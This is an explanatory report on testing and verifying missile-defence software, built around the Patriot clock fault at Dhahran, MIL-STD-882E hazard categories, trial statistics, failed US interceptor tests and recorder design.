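The error from the software fault at Dhahran would have exceeded this limit after about eight and a half hours. A requirement that the clock be "accurate" can't be tested unless it gives a numerical limit and a running time.

| Cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The program converts time wrongly | Converted time stays within 29 milliseconds of a separate clock for 30 days | Run the system for longer than that, and also start the counter at high values |
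| A radar report arrives late | The program uses the time of measurement and rejects reports that are too old | Delay reports by varying amounts |
| The radar has lost the target | No firing on a track without new measurements for 3.3 seconds | Cut the radar feed in the middle of a track |
| The target turns | The computer updates the intercept point until launch | Simulate a turn just before firing |
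| An approved shot waits for a launcher | Approval expires after ten seconds | Keep every launcher busy for 11 seconds |

Causes can also combine. If the clock is wrong by 20 milliseconds and an unrecorded delay adds another 20, each error is within the limit, but together they shift the target's calculated position by 68 metres. The analysis therefore needs a limit for the total error as well as for each cause.

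Engineers have to write the requirements before they plan the tests, because a late review of what the tests need to show can only approve tests they have already run. GAO's *Missile Defense* reports that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops most American missile defences, held this review less than eight weeks before it declared a group of 44 long-range interceptors ready in December 2017. Its officials considered 18 months to two years ideal.

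### How the American standard ranks hazards

American weapons programmes rank hazards with *MIL-STD-882E*, a Department of Defense safety standard from 2012. Its current version is Change 1 of September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). An Air Force rule of May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still cites the standard. A review had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024 (DeLuca (2024)), so a successor may follow. The categories below come from the 2012 text.

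Severity has four levels: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. Anything that could kill a person is catastrophic. Probability has five levels: frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable. Improbable generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if its probability is occasional or higher, a serious risk if it is remote and a medium risk if it is improbable. It never becomes a low risk unless designers eliminate it, and training and warnings do not count as elimination.

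These probabilities work for a metal pin, because engineers can count how often similar pins break. They do not work for software, which is usually written for one purpose and fails whenever the wrong conditions occur. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. This table gives the result for hazards that can kill:

| Software control category | What the software does | What engineers must analyse |
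|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance of a planned, safe intervention | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete its command, and has several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
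| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | Nothing further |

Categories 1 to 4 also require safety tests. The standard allows a programme to skip the work for category 1 or 2, but the programme must then record a high risk, which a senior official can accept.

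The step from category 2 to category 3 needs the closest scrutiny because it removes the duty to analyse the code. Category 3 requires redundant sources of information, so a manufacturer cannot justify it for a missile battery only by showing that the crew approves every shot. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had little information besides the computer's label. For such a crew, category 2 or even category 1 is more realistic.

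The standard also ranks controls from most to least effective. Applied to the Dhahran clock fault, the order would be:

1. Remove the hazard by design: subtract whole clock ticks before converting them to seconds.
2. Change the design to reduce the risk: store the converted time with more digits.
3. Add a safety device: force a restart after a set time.
4. Add a warning: sound an alarm when the system has run too long.
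5. Rely on procedures and training: tell crews to restart.

Programmes should avoid relying on the last type alone when a hazard could kill people. Before the Dhahran attack, the crews had only a message about "very long run times".

### What each kind of test can find

Programs often fail at the edge of a range, so testers try values just below, at and just above every limit. If an approval lasts ten seconds, they try shots at 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 seconds. Compass directions have an edge at north, so a program that averages readings of 359° and 1° by adding them and dividing by two gets 180°, which is due south. Testers can also start a 24-bit clock counter at 16,777,210 and watch it return to zero in less than a second, instead of waiting 19 days.

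**Long runs** find faults that build up over time. They should use a realistic number of tracks and last longer than any crew will keep the system running. Testers who record trends do not have to wait for a failure. A program that loses 0.5 per cent of its free memory a day would take 200 days to run out, but a week of measurements would show the loss.

Engineers test the alarms by injecting faults. They might set a clock 50 milliseconds slow, turn the north setting by one degree or switch off IFF, then note whether an alarm sounds, how soon, and whether the system would have fired in the meantime. They also need to test faults in combination, since USS Gettysburg had trouble with four sources of information in one evening. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs and 210 groups of four. Testers who can't try every combination should start with faults that share a cause, such as a power supply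 or a busy landing period.

In a replay, engineers feed recorded measurements from real engagements into new software. Recordings from days without engagements are just as useful, because every airliner that the new version labels as a missile is a false alarm. But a recording contains only what the old version kept, so if the old version discarded an echo outside its range gate, the new one cannot find it.

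*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a fiscal year 2025 review by the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), calls the analysis of real engagements highly valuable for improving software and choosing what to test next. The office could not analyse Patriot's performance in Ukraine because it had no access to the Army's data.

Engineers can also connect the real computers to simulated radar signals, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. They can then simulate dozens of missiles at once without launching any. Some American ground tests use laboratory networks and others use the live operational networks, according to DOT&E's review for 2017, *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*. The live networks are better for finding delays between units. In 2025 a preliminary exercise of this type exposed many integration problems before formal testing began.

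A simulation gives reliable results only if its model of the threat is accurate. Independent experts therefore have to accredit it, which means confirming that it matches reality closely enough for its purpose. The test office has complained about missing accreditation since 2010. In 2025, these tests still had no accredited model of Patriot, and the models of debris after an interception still needed validation. The debris models matter because falling debris confused the defence in 1991. The Missile Defense Agency also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole system in 2024, and the test office considers a full assessment impossible without one.

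Live firing exposes the system to conditions nobody thought to simulate, such as the real vibration of a rocket motor, but it is rare and expensive. Of nine flight tests that GAO examined in the agency's plan for 2017, the agency carried out six and delayed or dropped three. Many live tests are also meant to demonstrate one new capability, so they use fewer missiles and simpler conditions than a real attack.

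### How many faultless trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find what a faultless series supports, testers calculate the failure rate at which such a series would be only 5 per cent likely. For 300 trials:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.0099

Passing all 300 trials supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It doesn't support a much lower rate, because a system that fails on average once in 200 engagements would still have a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials.

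| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 46 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Showing by live firing that a failure is "improbable" in the standard's sense would take three million missiles, which is impractical, so only a simulation or an argument from the design can support that claim. Testers can check for wrong decisions to fire by replaying recorded air traffic. In 2003 Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 flights. To show that a new version does better, testers would need about 61,000 recorded flights without a wrong decision to fire. That is more than the coalition flew in that war, but it is feasible in a replay.

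The formula applies only if the trials resemble real use. If testers had run the faulty Patriot software against 300 simulated Scud attacks, each within an hour of a restart, the range gate would have shifted by no more than seven metres and the system could have passed every time. Running the same recorded attack 300 times is no better, because a program given the same inputs will normally produce the same result. The count also starts again when engineers change the software, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect what the earlier trials tested.

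Live tests alone leave a system's success rate very uncertain. An older Missile Defense Agency list shows nine successful intercepts in 17 attempts by the system that protects the American homeland. Even if all 17 trials had been identical, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28 to 77 per cent, and the agency changed the equipment between tests.

### Two failed missile-defence tests

#### The interceptor that did not launch

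On 15 December 2004 the Missile Defense Agency launched a target missile from Kodiak, Alaska, but the interceptor that was supposed to meet it stayed in its silo on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. According to the agency's *Integrated Flight Test Analysis Completed* (2005), the interceptor's automatic self-test found seconds before the planned launch that its flight computer had received too few "health and status" messages. The safety system then blocked the launch. The investigators blamed a minor timing problem in the communications and found that it would not have endangered the flight.

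The agency's director, Henry Obering, said that engineers had set the limit too strictly: "We did this to ourselves." The correction would take one line of code, according to SpaceNews (2005). This was the first intercept test with the type of booster rocket already in silos in Alaska and California, and the agency planned to correct the software there too.

A missing message justifies stopping a launch if it means the steering has failed, but not if messages normally arrive a little irregularly. Engineers could have measured the variation in timing on the ground over hundreds of self-tests. They also needed evidence that the lower limit would still catch a real fault, because relaxing an interlock after a false alarm can remove its protection.

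The interceptor again failed to launch in the repeat test on 14 February 2005 (Arms Control Association's *Ground-Based Interceptor Fails Again* (2005)), this time because a support arm in the silo did not retract. The test therefore did not show whether the interceptor would now fly.

#### The target marked as a friend

On 21 June 2017, an SM-3 Block IIA, a new ship-launched interceptor, missed a ballistic missile target off Hawaii. The Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Missile Defense Test Conducted* (2017) confirms the failure but gives no cause. A month later, Military Times' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* (2017) reported that a sailor managing the data link had accidentally marked the target as friendly, which caused the interceptor to self-destruct.

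That account comes from one unnamed source. The agency's director, Sam Greaves, did not comment on it, but said that investigators had ruled out the missile and the Aegis system as the root cause. Officials later told GAO that the interceptor had acted "as designed" and that the Navy was considering changes to its procedures. These statements are consistent with an operator's mistake but do not confirm it.

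If the account is right, the self-destruct function worked properly but acted on a wrong label. A program could have flagged the label as suspect, since no friendly aircraft flies like a ballistic missile. The agency moved the test's objectives to another test in January 2018 instead of repeating it, and that test also failed, according to preliminary reports.

In an earlier, officially confirmed case, an Aegis ship did not launch its interceptor during a fiscal year 2007 test because someone had entered the fire-control settings incorrectly, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)*. The Missile Defense Agency also lists operator error as the cause. Test plans should therefore include plausible typing mistakes, and engineers should fail any test in which the system accepts one without a warning.

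### What American testers found in 2025 and 2026

DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports continuing concerns in 2025 about the stability of the software in the Aegis displays and main radar. DOT&E judged one recent version of Aegis unsuitable for operations because it was not reliable or available enough. In exercises where the cruiser USS Chosin and the destroyer USS Mustin tracked objects together over a network that shares radar data, both Aegis and the network had performance problems. The details are classified, so the public can't tell whether the problems involved time or position errors. Mechanical and electrical trouble on Chosin shortened the test. The Navy does not expect to have an accredited simulation for the newest version until fiscal year 2028.

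For American missile defence as a whole, the office again listed systems' ability to work together among its five main concerns. The first tests of Golden Dome, a planned defence of the whole United States, concentrated on software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Starting there is sensible because a new link can carry an existing clock or alignment error to units that were working correctly.

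The test office has shrunk since May 2025, when the defence secretary ordered it to reduce its workforce and drop functions that the law did not require (GAO (2026)). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to field weapons sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the programmes on a faster development route. An assessor should therefore ask who tested a given version rather than assume that the independent office did.

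Involving crews more in testing would also make the Navy's results timelier and more useful, according to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026). Crews know how long they leave a system running and which warnings they ignore. A test plan based only on the manual will miss both.

### Proving that software meets its specification

Tests check some inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Suppose a program subtracts two readings of a 24-bit clock counter and converts the difference to seconds. Testing all of the roughly 280 trillion possible pairs of readings, at a million a second, would take nearly nine years.

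For a proof, engineers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do:

*For any two readings up to 100 ticks apart, the calculated interval is correct to within 10 microseconds, even if the counter returned to zero in between.*

The proof first shows that the difference in ticks is exact if the program subtracts the readings and ignores any overflow beyond 24 digits. It then shows that 100 ticks add an error of at most about 9.5 microseconds, because each tick adds about 0.095 microseconds with Patriot's stored value of 0.1. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies every logical step, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof.

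Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. Proofs now take much less work because AI models can write many of the steps, and the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Such a proof can show, for example, that no input up to a set size will cause memory errors, which often crash programs.

The Patriot program at Dhahran kept running but calculated the wrong position for the range gate. A proof that a tracking program cannot crash would be valuable, but it would not rule out this kind of error. For that, engineers would need to specify how accurate the range gate must be over a realistic running time. Patriot's designers expected crews to move every few hours. Even a flawless proof that the gate stayed accurate for 14 hours would not have applied to a battery that had been running for about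 100 hours.

Specifications can also leave out part of the program. A proof that the accurate time routine was correct would not have shown that programmers had inserted it everywhere it was needed. Nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as telling drones from birds.

The best candidates for formal proof are small programs with clear rules: time conversion, coordinate conversion, expiry of permissions and the interlocks that block firing. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. An assessor who can't follow the proof can still read the specification and ask a crew whether it describes how they use the system.

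### Correcting software quickly without adding faults

Correcting a fault can introduce new ones. Engineers look for these with regression tests, which repeat every earlier test on the new version. They should also add a test that reproduces the fault they have just corrected, and run it on the old version first. If the old version passes, the test doesn't detect the fault.

The new version can then run beside the old one on real air traffic, with no connection to the launchers. After that, a staged release sends it to a few units before the rest. Suppose three units each track 500 airliners a day. In two days they produce 3,000 tracks, which gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one track in 1,000. A fault that appears only under mass attack will not show up in two quiet days, so engineers still have to test for it in simulation.

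**Every unit should report its software version** over the data link, and commanders should assume that a unit that doesn't report has not been updated. A mixture of versions can cause errors. If the new version sends heights in metres and an old one reads them as feet, an aircraft at 3,000 metres appears to be at 3,000 feet (914 metres). Messages need a format number so that a unit can reject messages it cannot read correctly.

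Each unit should also keep the previous software version so that its crew can undo an update, and the crew should practise restoring it in timed drills. Restoring it brings back the fault that the update fixed, so the crew has to resume the precautions it used before the update.

Learned models need more retesting than hand-written programs, because engineers who retrain a model cannot limit the tests to the part they altered. They should compare the new model's errors with the old one's for each type of object and weather, and set the new model's thresholds again.

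#### When to release before testing is complete

Waiting for more tests leaves crews with the known fault, and releasing early exposes them to unknown ones. If both kinds of failure would do equal harm, the comparison is simple:

release early if daily risk from the known fault × extra days of testing > risk from new faults that the extra tests would catch

Suppose the known fault has a 2 per cent chance each day of letting a missile through, and five more days of testing would remove a 4 per cent risk from the new version. Waiting five days carries a risk of about 10 per cent, so early release is safer. If a temporary precaution such as regular restarts cuts the daily risk to 0.2 per cent, the risk of waiting falls to about 1 per cent, and the tests should come first. A good precaution therefore gives engineers time to test the new version before releasing it.

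Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and people under attack tend to overrate the fault they can see. The size of a change also doesn't reliably indicate its risk. The correction planned after the December 2004 test was a single line, but it helped determine whether a missile could launch. Any change to time conversion, coordinates or firing permission deserves the full set of tests, however short it is.

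Armed forces accept some of this risk. The Missile Defense Agency has released software updates for THAAD, an American ballistic missile defence system, in response to real attacks, and the Pentagon's test office says the updates still need appropriate operational testing. Releasing an update early is defensible in a war if complete tests follow. Faster delivery is easier to defend because it adds no faults. The Dhahran correction took about five days to write and another ten to arrive.

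### What a recorder must store

After an accident, investigators have to separate a wrong clock from a wrong position, a wrong track and a wrong decision. Each question needs its own data:

| Question | Data to record |
|---|---|
| Was the time right? | The raw clock count, the converted time and the reading of a separate clock |
| Did reports arrive late? | The time of measurement and the time of arrival |
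| Were position, level and north right? | Every setting, its source and any change, with the broadcast positions of passing airliners for comparison |
| Why did the track go wrong? | Echoes from before the range gate, predictions, gate limits and rejected reports |
| Where did the label come from? | IFF questions and replies with their directions, and the rule or model version that chose the label |
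| What did the crew know? | Screen contents, operator inputs, alarms and voice circuits |
| What allowed the shot? | Operating mode, permissions, interlocks, and launch and abort commands |

An investigator with the data in the first row could have diagnosed the Dhahran fault by comparing the raw count with the converted time. The recorder also needs its own clock. If it stamps everything with the system's converted time, the record will look consistent even when every time in it is wrong. Voice recordings matter too, because without them investigators could not establish what an operator on USS Vincennes told the captain.

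Most of this data is now easy to store. A thousand tracks, each updated once a second with 200 bytes of data, fill about 17 gigabytes a day. Raw radar signals take far more space, so the recorder may have to overwrite them after a few minutes unless an event triggers a save. Alarms, warnings from other units and a button for the crew should trigger a save, as well as launches. A recorder triggered only by launches would not have saved the signals at Dhahran, where the battery never fired.

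The recorder should receive data from the system over a one-way connection, so that a fault in the recorder cannot disturb the system. American recorders went unused in 1991 for fear of such a disturbance. The recorder should also encrypt its contents, since a captured recording would reveal how the system works.

Investigators then need access to the recorded data. Iran had not given Canada the recordings from the unit that shot down Flight PS752, and even the Pentagon's test office lacks the Army's Patriot data from Ukraine. A buyer can require this access for independent investigators in the contract, before anyone has a reason to withhold the data.
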